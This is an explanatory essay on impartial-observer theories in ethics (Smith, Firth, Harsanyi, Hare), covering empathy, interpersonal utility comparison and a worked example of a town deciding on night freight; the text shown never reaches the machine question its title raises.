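# Extended Sympathy and Ideal Observers: Impartial Judgment by Sympathizing with Everyone, and Whether Machines Could Do It

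## The idea of judging by sympathizing with everyone

Several theories in moral philosophy and welfare economics explain impartial moral judgment by describing the judge who would make it. This judge imagines being in the position of each person a decision affects, understands what the decision means to that person, and favours nobody. On these theories, the right or best option is the one this judge would approve or choose. The idea owes most to eighteenth-century Scotland, and to Adam Smith in particular. The philosopher Roderick Firth and the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi revived it in the twentieth century.

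The reasoning is that people who judge a conflict of interests badly tend to do so because they don't understand what is at stake for someone else, or because they understand it but favour themselves and their friends. Sympathy with everyone removes the ignorance and having no favourites removes the bias, so a judge with both will judge rightly if those are the only ways to go wrong.

That "if" is a large assumption. A judge could know what a new road means to every household along it, care about them all equally, and still be unable to decide, because one family gains what another loses. She has to compare the gain with the loss, then combine many such comparisons into one verdict, and it isn't obvious that she could do either just by sympathizing more.

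### Observers who react and observers who choose

One kind of imagined judge contemplates an action and feels approval or disapproval. Smith's impartial spectator and Firth's ideal observer are both of this kind. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's formula, on which calling something right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Smith's spectator looks at a quarrel between two people "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular tie to either.

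Vickrey and Harsanyi each imagine an observer who chooses a society to live in, knowing that he has the same chance of ending up in anyone's place. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) locates the novelty in their treatment of impartiality. Ordinarily, being impartial means disregarding what is irrelevant to the case, such as which of the parties is your cousin. Vickrey and Harsanyi instead make the observer impartial by keeping him from knowing who he will turn out to be, so he can't favour himself or his cousin.

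The spectator is impartial because he has no stake in the outcome, while the chooser is impartial because he has a stake in every position and prudence makes him attend to all of them. The chooser can use the existing theory of rational choice under risk to turn conflicting interests into a ranking. The spectator has no such method, and a defender of Smith may count that as a merit. Ben-Moshe denies that the impartial spectator is a device for maximizing utility, or that he fuses many people's desires into one.

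### Sympathy, empathy and goodwill

The word "sympathy" causes confusion because its meaning has changed. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith used it for "our fellow-feeling with any passion whatever", including joy and resentment, and reserved "pity" and "compassion" for fellow-feeling with sorrow. Much of what he described would now be called "empathy", a word the psychologist Edward Titchener coined in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* treats replacing Smith's "sympathy" with "empathy" as technically an error, but one with some truth in it.

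In current usage, empathy and sympathy mean different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, a person empathizes when she shares or re-enacts what someone else feels or thinks and knows that she is doing so because of that person. This knowledge separates empathy from emotional contagion, as when someone panics because the crowd is panicking. A person sympathizes when she feels sorry or concerned for someone because she cares how he fares. She need not share his feeling, so she can be concerned for a furious man without being furious herself.

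Empathy often leads to sympathy, but each can occur without the other. Nurses who see suffering every day may keep registering it after their concern has worn out. Other people become so upset by a stranger's pain that they only want to get away from it, a state psychologists call personal distress. A historian may come to understand how a tyrant thinks and still wish him nothing but ill, and a swindler needs to understand his victim well. As Mongin writes, "Empathy does not imply benevolence, just interest." Sympathy can also arise without empathy, since a detached recognition that somebody needs help can be enough for concern.

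Entering everyone's position takes empathy, but the theory also needs the judge to have sympathy. Harsanyi wrote of a "sympathetic but impartial observer", yet on Mongin's reading this observer's empathy is mainly intellectual, and he could deduce other people's preferences without feeling anything. He counts as sympathetic because a rule requires him to rank any two situations for the same person as that person does. The same is true of "extended sympathy", which involves no tenderness either. Economists after Kenneth Arrow gave that name to judgments that one situation is better for one person than another situation is for somebody else. In these theories, goodwill comes from a stipulation about whose preferences count, not from imagination, however good.

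### Two ways of changing places

Suppose a colleague is in hospital with a broken leg, and you wonder whether to visit. In the imagine-self exercise, you put yourself, tastes included, into her situation. You picture yourself in that bed, bored by the second afternoon and wanting company, and you decide to go. In the imagine-other exercise, you picture *her* in the bed, with her own tastes. If she is a private person who hates to be seen in a hospital gown, you would send a card instead.

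Smith's book contains both exercises. At its start he explains that we learn what others feel "by changing places in fancy" with them and conceiving what we ourselves would feel, which is imagine-self. He also saw that this can give us feelings the other person doesn't have. We look with horror at a man who has lost his reason, while he laughs and sings, unaware of any misery. Our horror comes from imagining what we would feel if we were reduced to his condition and could, impossibly, still look at it with a sound mind. Towards the end of the book, as Ben-Moshe points out, Smith describes the other exercise, in which one imagines being B in B's situation and not merely oneself there.

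The two economists differ in the same way. Vickrey's observer doesn't know which income he will get, but he keeps his own tastes and values every income by them. Harsanyi's observer takes on each person's tastes and circumstances. Mongin thinks only Harsanyi's version comes near to impartiality. An observer who measures everyone's life by his own preferences is still judging from his own point of view, even if he has forgotten which life is his. That seems right. The visitor with his grapes and cheerful conversation hasn't exactly favoured himself over the patient, but he has let his own tastes decide what is good for her.

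Psychologists have found that the two exercises also affect the people who perform them differently. In *Perspective-Taking*, Batson and colleagues (1997) played undergraduates a made-up radio interview with a person in serious need. Imagining how the speaker felt produced empathy, while imagining how they themselves would feel produced both empathy and distress. In other experiments by Batson's group, summarized in *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions*, participants assigned a desirable task and a neutral one between themselves and another person. Those who imagined themselves in the other's situation were no more willing to give away the desirable task than participants with no such instruction, but those who imagined the other's feelings were more willing. These are laboratory situations with little at stake, but they are evidence against the hope that every way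 of imagining oneself in another's place makes a person fairer.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Lobchuk and colleagues asked informal caregivers to rate the symptoms of cancer patients and compared these with the patients' own ratings. Caregivers who imagined the patient tended to come closer than those who imagined themselves ill. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, a randomised trial with parents of children with cancer, lists a poor measure of accuracy among the limits of those studies, so they support imagine-other only modestly.

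Imagine-other has limits too. Nobody can become another person by imagining him; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Peter Goldie, treats this as conceptually impossible. One can get closer, to varying degrees, by setting aside attitudes the other person lacks and temporarily taking on some that he has. Success depends a good deal on overlapping experience. Someone who has never been a soldier or a parent may need testimony, novels and patience to get even part of the way. With some people (the encyclopedia mentions school shooters), most of us fail and resort to explaining them from outside. Goldie himself was more sceptical. *Virtual Reality Not for “Being Someone” but for “Being in Someone Else's Shoes”* notes that he attacked imagine-other but left imagine-self alone. That is awkward for Harsanyi, because his observer has to use imagine-other unless deduction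 can take its place.

### Putting numbers on what the observer finds

Suppose the observer has understood everyone correctly. To use his findings, he needs to write them down, which economists do with utilities. How much we can infer from a utility depends on how it was obtained.

*Ordinal utility* records only the order of a person's preferences. If Dora prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The big gap between 100 and 2 means nothing. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order is allowed.

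*Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*, which takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, draws on preferences between gambles and so carries more. Give coffee the value 1 and water the value 0. Now offer Dora a choice between tea for certain and a gamble that yields coffee with probability *p* and water otherwise, and adjust *p* until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, then tea has the value

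0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Only the zero and the unit of Dora's scale were free choices, so we can multiply all her numbers by the same positive constant and add another constant, replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is greater than zero. If we multiply by ten and add five, coffee, tea and water become 15, 12 and 5, and the step from water to tea is still seven-thirds of the step from tea to coffee. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0. This preserves the order, which is all an ordinalist needs, but the step from water to tea is now slightly the smaller of the two, and the value for tea no longer fits the gamble Dora accepted. It is disputed whether 0.7 also measures how *good* tea is for her, as opposed to how she feels about taking risks for coffee.

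All of this concerns one person. Two people can be compared in two ways. Suppose a reform takes Dora from 2 to 3 and Emil from 7 to 9. A *level comparison* is about who is better off, which is Emil both before and after the reform. A *unit comparison* is about whose gain or loss is larger, which is again Emil's, since he gains 2 and Dora gains 1.

Who is better off and who gains more are separate pieces of information, and either can change without the other. If we add 10 to both of Dora's numbers, she goes from 12 to 13. Her gain is still half of Emil's, but she is now better off than he is. If we instead multiply her original numbers by 2.5, she goes from 5 to 7.5. She is still worse off than Emil at both times, but her gain is now larger than his. Both changes are of the form *au* + *b*, and Dora's own preferences, including those over gambles, fit all three sets of numbers equally well.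 Neither her choices nor Emil's determine which set should be compared with his.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, define what can be compared between people by which changes of scale leave the available information intact. If each person's numbers may have their own *a* and *b*, neither levels nor gains can be compared between people. If everyone's numbers must undergo the same change, but any order-preserving change will do, levels are comparable and gains are not. Taking natural logarithms of all four numbers, for example, leaves Emil ahead throughout but makes Dora's gain (about 0.41) larger than his (about 0.25). If everyone's numbers must share the same *a* and the same *b*, both levels and gains are comparable. Saying that Emil is better off *and* that he gains more requires a scale of this last kind.

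### A town with a night road

Suppose a town must choose between night freight (N), which lets lorries through after dark, and quiet nights (Q), which keeps them out. The choice affects three people: Ana, a shopkeeper; Ben, a lorry driver; and Chandra, who lives beside the road. One observer has imagined being each person under each policy, with that person's own tastes, and has placed the six results on a common scale that allows both level and unit comparisons.

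| | Night freight (N) | Quiet nights (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, shopkeeper | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Ben, driver | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chandra, lives by the road | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The numbers are assumed rather than measured. Ben with the freight and Chandra with her quiet nights are equally well off at 0.80, which is a level comparison. Chandra would lose 0.76 from a move to night freight, more than the 0.60 Ana would gain, which is a unit comparison.

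The observer arrived at 0.04 by imagining being Chandra, not by imagining himself in her place. A heavy sleeper who pictured his own nights in her bedroom might have written 0.70. Ana's row also depends on the observer's judgment. Her own preferences establish only that she wants the freight. Because there are only two options, any two numbers with the larger under N would represent her preferences equally well, even as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The observer chose 0.90 and 0.30, rather than 0.55 and 0.50, by judging how her life compares with Ben's and Chandra's.

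## Adam Smith's impartial spectator and Firth's ideal observer

A stranger with no stake in the road might sit through the town's meeting about night freight and find Ana's anger excessive and Chandra's about right. Smith built his theory of moral judgment from reactions like these, and he introduces the impartial spectator only after much discussion of how ordinary people observe one another.

### From sympathy to conscience

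Smith's spectator attends to the situation more than to the feeling it produces. When Chandra describes the lorries, the stranger imagines lying in her bedroom at three in the morning and notices what he would feel there. He then compares that feeling with the one she shows. If the two roughly match, he sympathizes with her, and noticing the match makes him approve of her reaction. If her feeling is far stronger than any he can summon by imagining her situation, he can't sympathize with it, and he disapproves.

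Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, gives the example of a man who is very upset over a minor scratch on his knee. We may know exactly how upset he is and still not sympathize. David Hume held that to think of another person's pain is already to have a painful feeling, located in one's image of that person, so on his account we would sympathize with the man simply because he is so upset. Harman thinks Smith improved on this account. For Smith, we sympathize only if the man is upset about something that would upset us.

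So far this is only a theory of approval, and people approve of all sorts of things. But the people we watch also watch us, and on Harman's reading of Smith they want our sympathy as much as we want to be able to give it. That gives Chandra a motive to calm her anger to a level the others in the room can share. Ben-Moshe adds that a passion loses some of its force when we see it reflected in other people, so someone who regularly views his own conduct through their eyes tends to become more impartial.

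He also finds that the other people are poor judges, because some don't know the facts and others have something to gain. Ben's fellow drivers, for example, will cheer whatever he says about the freight. Smith believed that we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that we dread deserving blame even when nobody is blaming us. We therefore need a better judge than the people around us, so we imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no connection with anybody in the case. Smith calls this bystander the impartial spectator, and also conscience. We build him up gradually from what we see of our own and other people's conduct, and we keep correcting him, since even the wise and virtuous only approximate his judgments.

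An imagined spectator can overrule everyone actually present. We can resent an injustice that the victim doesn't, because we can imagine ourselves in the victim's situation. For example, Smith thought infanticide in ancient Greece was barbarous, even though long custom had led the whole society to accept it.

Hume worried more about the unevenness of sympathy. We feel less for people who are far away, and less still for those we imagine only dimly, so if we each judged from our own position, we would contradict one another. His remedy, in a passage quoted in Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), is that we "fix on some steady and general points of view" and judge people's characters from there. We share this general point of view so that we can talk to each other and cooperate. From it, we approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to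 others. Harman thinks Hume's account tends towards utilitarianism, because Hume's spectator is pleased by whatever usually makes people happier. He finds no such tendency in Smith, whose spectators value self-control highly.

### One society's spectator, or everyone's

A conscience formed from one's neighbours' judgments may well share their prejudices, and some of what Smith wrote encourages this worry. He said that politeness highly esteemed in Russia would be thought rude at the French court, and that a degree of thrift that seems excessive in a Polish nobleman would seem extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. He was doing more than reporting these differences, since he thought that a nation's manners, on the whole, suit its situation. Yet in a passage added in the second edition, he called the spectator "merely a man in general" and "the representative of mankind".

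Ben-Moshe reconciles these remarks by supposing two stages. A *societal* spectator corrects for missing facts and self-interest but accepts his society's standards. In a slaveholding society, he would make sure that slaveholders dealt fairly with one another. A *universal* spectator considers everyone an action affects, so he can judge a whole society to be wrong. He still allows local manners within limits. He would let the French court keep its politeness but would forbid slavery in any society.

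In Ben-Moshe's account, a slaveholder begins to change by learning more about the people he holds and imagining himself in their situation. This starts to change whose interests weigh on his conscience. He becomes better able to imagine being one of them, rather than himself in their place, and eventually sees their interests as equal to his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In an essay of 1788, Newton answers the usual claims about Africans from his own experience. He had often slept in their towns, in a house full of trade goods with a mat for a door, and nobody robbed him. He also asks his readers to consider the feelings of a captive who has never seen the sea and expects his buyers to eat him.

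Newton's case is only suggestive. He wrote forty years after a religious conversion that may explain part of his change of mind, and Ben-Moshe grants that the essay doesn't show that he reached the universal standpoint. The path also begins with a slaveholder who is willing to imagine himself in the hold, and others who had the same facts never took that step. Still, if some people can follow this path, then a conscience formed in a bad society can outgrow it, which is all that Smith's theory requires here.

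### Firth's definition

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) keeps Smith's impartial judge but omits his account of how people come to imagine such a judge. Firth was asking what moral statements mean, and he answered that "right" refers to how any ideal observer would react.

Harman explains these theories by comparing them with a theory of colour. A red jumper may look orange under yellow light, but it is red because it would look red to normal observers in good white light. Similarly, an action that seems hateful to biased or ignorant onlookers is right if impartial people who knew the facts would favour it. These impartial people need not exist, and the action need not have happened yet, since an observer can react to a description of it.

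For Firth, the observer's reaction *makes* the action right. Kawall (2006) stresses in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that the observer is not an expert at detecting rightness that already exists. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love good actions because they are good, or whether the actions are good because the gods love them. Firth has to give the second answer, with the observer in place of the gods. His observer must therefore favour an action for some reason other than its rightness, such as the suffering it prevents, since otherwise he would be favouring it because he favours it.

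Firth called his theory absolutist because the meaning of a moral statement doesn't shift with the speaker. If Ana calls a ban on night lorries wrong and Chandra calls it right, they are contradicting each other about how an ideal observer would react, not just reporting their own feelings, and at most one of them is correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement*, a 2022 article in *Dialogue*, defends the theory on this ground. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who argued with Firth in print in the 1950s, credited the theory with other merits, including that it gives feelings a place in moral thinking while still allowing moral opinions to be mistaken. The theory also explains why we seek advice from people who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent.

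### The six traits

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Each trait is meant to rule out a way of judging badly.

Firth makes the ideal observer omniscient to rule out reactions that would have been different if the observer had known more. This seems excessive, since nobody needs to know everything to judge one road. Firth considered requiring knowledge of only the relevant facts, but he saw no way to specify them without circularity. On his theory, a fact is relevant if knowing it would change an ideal observer's reaction, so the definition of an ideal observer would depend on already knowing what one is.

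Firth credited Brandt with a way round this problem. We start with a judge who has no beliefs, give him facts one at a time, and keep those that change his reaction. Firth's counterexample was a judge who knows that a man and a woman are not married but doesn't know that they are engaged. If we tell him that the man has married somebody else, he has no reaction, so the test discards this fact even though the marriage broke a promise.

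Campbell repairs the test by removing the facts in every possible order. Suppose a husband gives his wife lilies, which make her smile at his kindness and laugh at an old joke. Either fact alone would make the judge want the husband to give the flowers. If a judge who knows both facts first loses knowledge of the smile, his desire remains because he still knows about the laugh. If he then loses knowledge of the laugh, the desire disappears. In the reverse order, losing knowledge of the smile makes the difference. Campbell counts a fact as relevant if removing it makes a difference in at least one order, so both facts are relevant. This seems to work when the number of facts is finite, because facts that never make a difference can be removed one by one and the remaining judge will still react as the omniscient one would. The test is no help in making actual judgments, since ten facts already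 have 3,628,800 orders and one would need to know the observer's reaction at every step. Campbell offers it only as proof that "relevant" can be defined without circularity.

The requirement of omnipercipience rules out a judge who has read the noise survey but can't picture the nights. Firth noted that moralists have blamed many crimes on a lack of imagination, and that some thought we treat strangers worse than brothers largely because we imagine strangers' joys and sorrows less vividly. He admitted that omnipercipience is close to omniscience. Campbell classifies it under knowledge, as a capacity for learning facts about other people's experiences.

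A disinterested judge has no personal stake in the matter, which disqualifies the councillor whose cousin owns the haulage firm. The judge still needs general interests, because someone who didn't care whether people slept or starved would have no basis for reacting. Disinterestedness must therefore exclude only interests that attach to particular people.

Firth's readers have taken "dispassionate" in different ways. On a narrow reading it excludes feelings aimed at particular people as such, like a grudge against Ben or a soft spot for Chandra. On a wide reading it excludes emotion altogether. Jonathan Harrison, an early commentator, objected to the trait on the ground that sympathy stirs the passions of Smith's spectator, an objection that has force only on the wide reading. (What Harrison himself wanted is also in dispute. Campbell reports him as rejecting the requirement, while Rankin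 (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, reports him as keeping it and argues against him that the judge must be passionate.)

The narrow reading is better. Firth said it would not be a logical mistake to give an ideal observer love and compassion. It would have been a logical mistake if his definition had already excluded all feeling. Campbell takes the remark to be about circularity, so it doesn't settle the question. But Brandt's praise for the place the theory gives to our sympathies would also make little sense if the observer had none.

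Consistency excludes a judge who approves of an act on Monday and disapproves of it on Tuesday, when nothing about the act has changed. The last trait, normality, keeps the observer human in every other respect. Without it, Firth would have described a mind with perfect information whose likes and dislikes nobody could predict.

### Imagination without concern

Firth's list of the ideal observer's traits doesn't include kindness, though writers have often added it. Hare summarized the theory as requiring an observer who is impartial between the parties and "equally benevolent to them all". Campbell points out that Firth was the only philosopher Hare cited for this. Firth had considered love and compassion but left them out. He thought that someone who has them may be a better person but isn't necessarily a better judge. Whatever they contribute to judging comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness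 that go with them, and an ideal observer already has both.

Omnipercipience doesn't make an observer care about the people he imagines, any more than understanding a victim makes a swindler care about him. A man who took pleasure in suffering, no matter whose, could imagine it perfectly, have no favourites or grudges, and always react to the same act in the same way. He would meet all of Firth's conditions except normality. If Firth's observer cares about the people he imagines, it is because normal people mostly do, and Firth doesn't specify how much they care.

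Smith doesn't define his spectator as benevolent either. On Campbell's reading, the spectator comes to like benevolence by imagining himself receiving it. Campbell's own theory defines the observer as having an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, which results in an unusual form of utilitarianism. (Rawls, too, associated classical utilitarianism with an impartial sympathetic spectator.) Harrison came to think that including a character trait such as benevolence in the definition is circular, because one includes it only if one already believes that it makes for good moral judgment. Campbell disputes this. Firth's shorter list of qualities mostly avoids the problem, though critics make the same complaint about impartiality. Ben-Moshe accepts the complaint in Smith's case, and replies that even a slaveholder expects a judge to be impartial between slaveholders.

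### Whether ideal observers would agree

Under Firth's formula, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it and wrong if any would disapprove, where "any" means "every". Suppose that two observers have all six traits, but one approves of night freight and the other disapproves. Then ideal observers don't all approve or all disapprove, so night freight is neither right nor wrong under the formula. A few cases like that would do the theory no harm, but if there were many, very few acts would be right or wrong.

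Brandt accepted that ideal observers might disagree and defended a relativist version of the theory, in which what makes a moral statement true can vary with the person making it. Thomas Carson took a middle position in 1984, arguing that if ideal observers agree about some moral questions and not others, then some have objectively correct answers and others don't. Ben-Moshe adapts this view to Smith. In his version, the universal spectator rules out slavery everywhere, while societal spectators can differ about thrift. Charles Taliaferro replied to Carson that there is no reason to expect ideal observers to disagree at all. He reports both sides in his 2005 encyclopedia entry, *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*.

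Taliaferro's confidence has some basis. Most moral quarrels involve somebody who is misinformed, has a stake, or can't imagine what it is like for the other side, and ideal observers have none of these failings. If the quarrel about the road were only over whether the lorries wake people up, two omniscient judges could not disagree.

But normal people differ in temperament as well as in information. Some are moved more by one person's severe loss, others by several people's moderate gains. Neither group need be ignorant or partial, so the first five traits wouldn't make them agree. Only "otherwise normal" could do that, by counting one temperament as normal, and then much of morality would depend on what "normal" means. Carson's intermediate position looks like the safest of the three. Ideal observers would very likely agree about torture, but it is less clear that they would agree about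 the freight.

### Knowing how an ideal observer would react

Firth said that a plausible description of an ideal observer would partly describe God. The feminist philosopher Donna Haraway calls appeals to such a perspective "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Linda Zagzebski argues that anyone can be impartial for a while with some effort, but that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, and harder still to imagine how one would then respond. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining why such an observer would not have suited Hume, argues that we can neither take up the observer's point of view nor anticipate her reactions. Our guesses about her reactions would differ just as our guesses about the consequences do, so appealing to her would not give us a common standard.

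Kawall replies that a standard need not be a decision procedure. The theory is about what rightness consists in, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine being omniscient. To apply it, we would only need to predict the observer's reactions, and we can predict the reactions of a creature whose standpoint we can't occupy, as zoologists do when they predict a bat's behavior without being able to echolocate.

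This also lets Kawall adopt his opponents' advice. Margaret Urban Walker complains that moral philosophers picture judges and observers when they should be studying how close friends, loving parents and gifted counsellors find out what a situation is like for somebody else. Marilyn Friedman recommends dialogue, because other people can often see a prejudice that the person who has it cannot. Kawall says that if these methods work, a believer in ideal observers should use them, because they bring a person nearer to what an ideal observer would know.

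He also answers the sceptic. Reliable judgment about an ideal observer's reactions is enough, since most philosophers have stopped requiring certainty for knowledge in any field. We can't rule out with certainty that an ideal observer's reaction to a white lie depends on the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri, but nobody has given a reason to believe it does.

All this is convincing for easy cases. We know how an ideal observer would react to torture, though we didn't need one to know what to think of torture. The comparison with bats works less well for hard cases. A zoologist who predicts wrongly can discover the mistake by watching the bat. Nobody has ever watched an ideal observer react, so two sincere people who predict different reactions to the night freight can't find out which of them is reliable. That was Sayre-McCord's complaint about the missing common standard, and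 the point about decision procedures doesn't answer it.

Walker also asks how we should imagine "the salience and priority for God of what God sees". Kawall takes this as a worry about obscure facts, like the weather on that planet, but it seems to be about the observer's priorities. We could give her exactly the facts we have and still not know which of them would matter most to her.

Smith's spectator is easier to consult than Firth's ideal observer, because we model him on people we know. Ben-Moshe counts this in the spectator's favour, but concedes that a complicated political decision may need more information than any human being can hold, and notes that utilitarians have the same problem.

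### Why anyone should care

Even if we knew how the observer would react, why should that move anyone? Harman once argued in a textbook that theories of this kind give people the wrong motive. A decent person keeps a promise because she made it. If rightness consists in the approval of spectators, then wanting to do right seems to consist in wanting their approval, which is closer to vanity than to morality. Nick Zangwill similarly objects that people sometimes do a thing just because it is right, not to be the sort of person certain judges would approve of. A different form of the difficulty remains if the judge is hypothetical. As Taliaferro notes, someone making a moral judgment may have no interest in how a nonexistent observer would respond.

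A defender can say that the agent never thinks about the observer. She thinks "let me keep the promise", and an ideal observer would happen to approve. Harman finds this incomplete, because it can hardly be a coincidence that moral people keep doing what impartial spectators would favour. A satisfactory theory has to explain what moves the agent, what moves the spectator, and why the agent does what the spectator would favour.

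Francis Hutcheson, who taught Smith, explained both the agent's motive and the spectator's approval by benevolence, which makes the agent want people to be happy and makes the spectator glad when they are. Harman objects that benevolence is too weak. People's reluctance to kill, steal or break a promise is often as strong as their self-interest, while their general goodwill towards mankind is much weaker. Hume explained such cases largely by self-interest, since nobody wants to deal with a cheat. That motive is strong enough, but it makes the honest man resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who gives children the right change because cheating them would be bad for business.

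Harman withdrew his objection because he found in Smith a motive that he thought was both strong enough and properly directed. Agents want sympathy, so they try to have feelings that a spectator could share. This changes what they feel as well as what they do, whereas the shopkeeper only has to watch his behaviour. Ben-Moshe puts more weight on the desire to be praiseworthy. Someone who wants to deserve approval is no longer trying to please an audience, since she would rather be right and unpopular than wrong and popular. The judgments of Smith's spectator matter to her because she created him to satisfy this desire.

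Firth can't borrow much of this. We want sympathy from people more or less like ourselves, and it isn't clear that anyone wants it from an omniscient being. Rankin's case for a passionate judge rests partly on this, since she thinks only such a judge could provide a motive. Firth's best remaining defence is that he was explaining what "right" means, and that why people do right is a question for psychology.

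Taliaferro describes a more modest version of the theory, which gives people some reason to care what the observer would approve of. In this version, the observer defines the moral point of view rather than the meaning of "right". Someone who asks a moral question is then aiming to be impartial, to know the relevant facts and to have a feeling for everyone's position. Taliaferro points out that it would be peculiar for Ana to disapprove of the ban while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew more and understood how Chandra feels. Anyone who wants her moral opinions to be correct has a reason to care about that, though it won't move somebody who doesn't mind being wrong.

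### Chandra's loss and Ana's gain

If Firth's observer judged the night road, he would know the traffic counts and the takings of Ana's shop, because he is omniscient. Because he is also omnipercipient, he would vividly imagine all six positions in the table at once, including Chandra's 0.04. He would own no shares in the haulage firm and have no special fondness for Ben. If he approved of the freight one day, he would approve of it the next. In all other respects, he would react as a normal human being does.

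This doesn't determine how he will weigh Chandra's loss of 0.76 against Ana's gain of 0.60. He might favour quiet nights because Chandra's loss is larger. He might add Ben's gain of 0.30 to Ana's and favour the freight, because the total of 0.90 is more than 0.76. Or he might think life at 0.04 so wretched that he never does the sum. He could do any of these with full knowledge, a perfect imagination and no favourites, and consistency would only stop him from changing his mind about the same road.

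Smith's spectator has the same problem. He corrects the way self-love magnifies our own concerns, and Ana needs that correction when she compares her trade with Chandra's sleep. But the stranger at the meeting has no self-love to correct in this case, and he still has to weigh Ana's trade against Chandra's sleep.

Firth could fairly answer that he set out to say what "right" means, not to give a method of weighing. On his theory, the weighing is part of the observer's reaction, whatever that turns out to be. But then his theory has an answer about the freight only if every ideal observer would weigh the loss against the gains and reach the same verdict. They might, if normal people all do, but we can't tell from Firth's six traits what that verdict would be.

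## Hare's argument from taking on other people's preferences

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought he could say exactly how a fully sympathetic judge would weigh Ana's trade against Chandra's sleep. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who uses the word "ought" properly, knows the facts and fully imagines being each person involved must conclude that we ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. He didn't see this as a rival to ideal observer theory, which he had already claimed in *Rules of war and moral reasoning* (1972) was equivalent in practice to his own theory, two forms of utilitarianism and a theory of rational contractors.

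### From "ought" to a sum

Hare's first premise is that moral language is prescriptive and *universalizable*. Someone who says "I ought to do this" prescribes doing it, so she can't sincerely accept the judgment without wanting it done. She also commits herself to the same judgment about every case with the same general features, no matter who occupies which role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example from 1963. B wants to put A in prison for debt, but B himself owes money to C. If B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he has to accept that C should imprison him. Paying off C wouldn't help, because B would still be prescribing his own imprisonment for the hypothetical case in which he is A. For Hare, being A includes having A's tastes and wishes, so imagining that case is the imagine-other exercise.

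Universalizability alone settles few moral questions. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, points out that a libertarian can consistently say that taxing other people to support poor mothers would be wrong even if he were one of the mothers. In 1963 Hare conceded that a "fanatic" could escape the argument. B does not contradict himself if he is so devoted to the ideal of making life hard for debtors that he would accept prison for himself.

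The second premise is meant to stop the fanatic. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named it *conditional reflection*, and Hare wrote that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (quoted in Daskal (2019), *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*). Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, states the premise as follows. If I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, then I now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. So once Ana fully knows how much Chandra wants quiet nights, she acquires an equally strong wish that the lorries stay away in the case where she is Chandra. She can still want the freight in the case where she is Ana.

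Ana now has all of these wishes, and Hare concludes that she should settle the conflict between them as she would any other conflict among her own wishes. His example is a motorist who can park only by moving a bicycle. If the bicycle were his own, he would move it as long as that was less trouble than not parking. If it belongs to a cyclist who mildly objects, full knowledge of the objection gives the motorist a mild objection of his own, and he still moves the bicycle because his wish to park is stronger.

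When more people are involved, there are more preferences to balance. If the differences between the table's two columns measure how strongly each person prefers one policy, Ana's +0.60 and Ben's +0.30 for the freight outweigh Chandra's −0.76 against it by 0.14, so the town ought to let the lorries in. Firth's list of traits couldn't supply such a definite verdict. But this method requires a common scale for different people's preferences, and Rabinowicz remarks that Hare more or less takes one for granted.

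The second premise would also connect imagination with concern. Most of the traits Firth gives his observer would not stop him from imagining suffering perfectly and enjoying it. On Hare's account, nobody can fully know Chandra's misery without wanting to be spared it if they were in her place. If the premise is true, Hare does not need to add benevolence to his judge's qualities.

### The archangel and the prole

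Nobody at the town meeting could carry out this exercise properly. Hare imagines an *archangel* who could, and Kawall counts this archangel as an ideal observer. In a passage quoted in *Philosophers*, Hare gives him "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". The archangel immediately sees all the properties of a new situation and the consequences of each option. He then frames a principle, perhaps a very specific one, that he could accept whatever his position in the situation. Hare's *prole* can't think like this at all, and lives by simple rules and the feelings that go with them. The archangel and the prole are roles rather than classes of people, and each of us has to learn when to play each one.

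We need the rules because we lack time and information and easily deceive ourselves. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat prohibition if people applied it correctly. But people who wanted an affair would persuade themselves that the marriage was already breaking up, so the flat prohibition may be the better one to teach. Hare gives a similar answer to a standard objection to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff can prevent a mass lynching by executing one suspect. Even if the execution would do more good, an archangel might want real sheriffs to be incapable of considering it.

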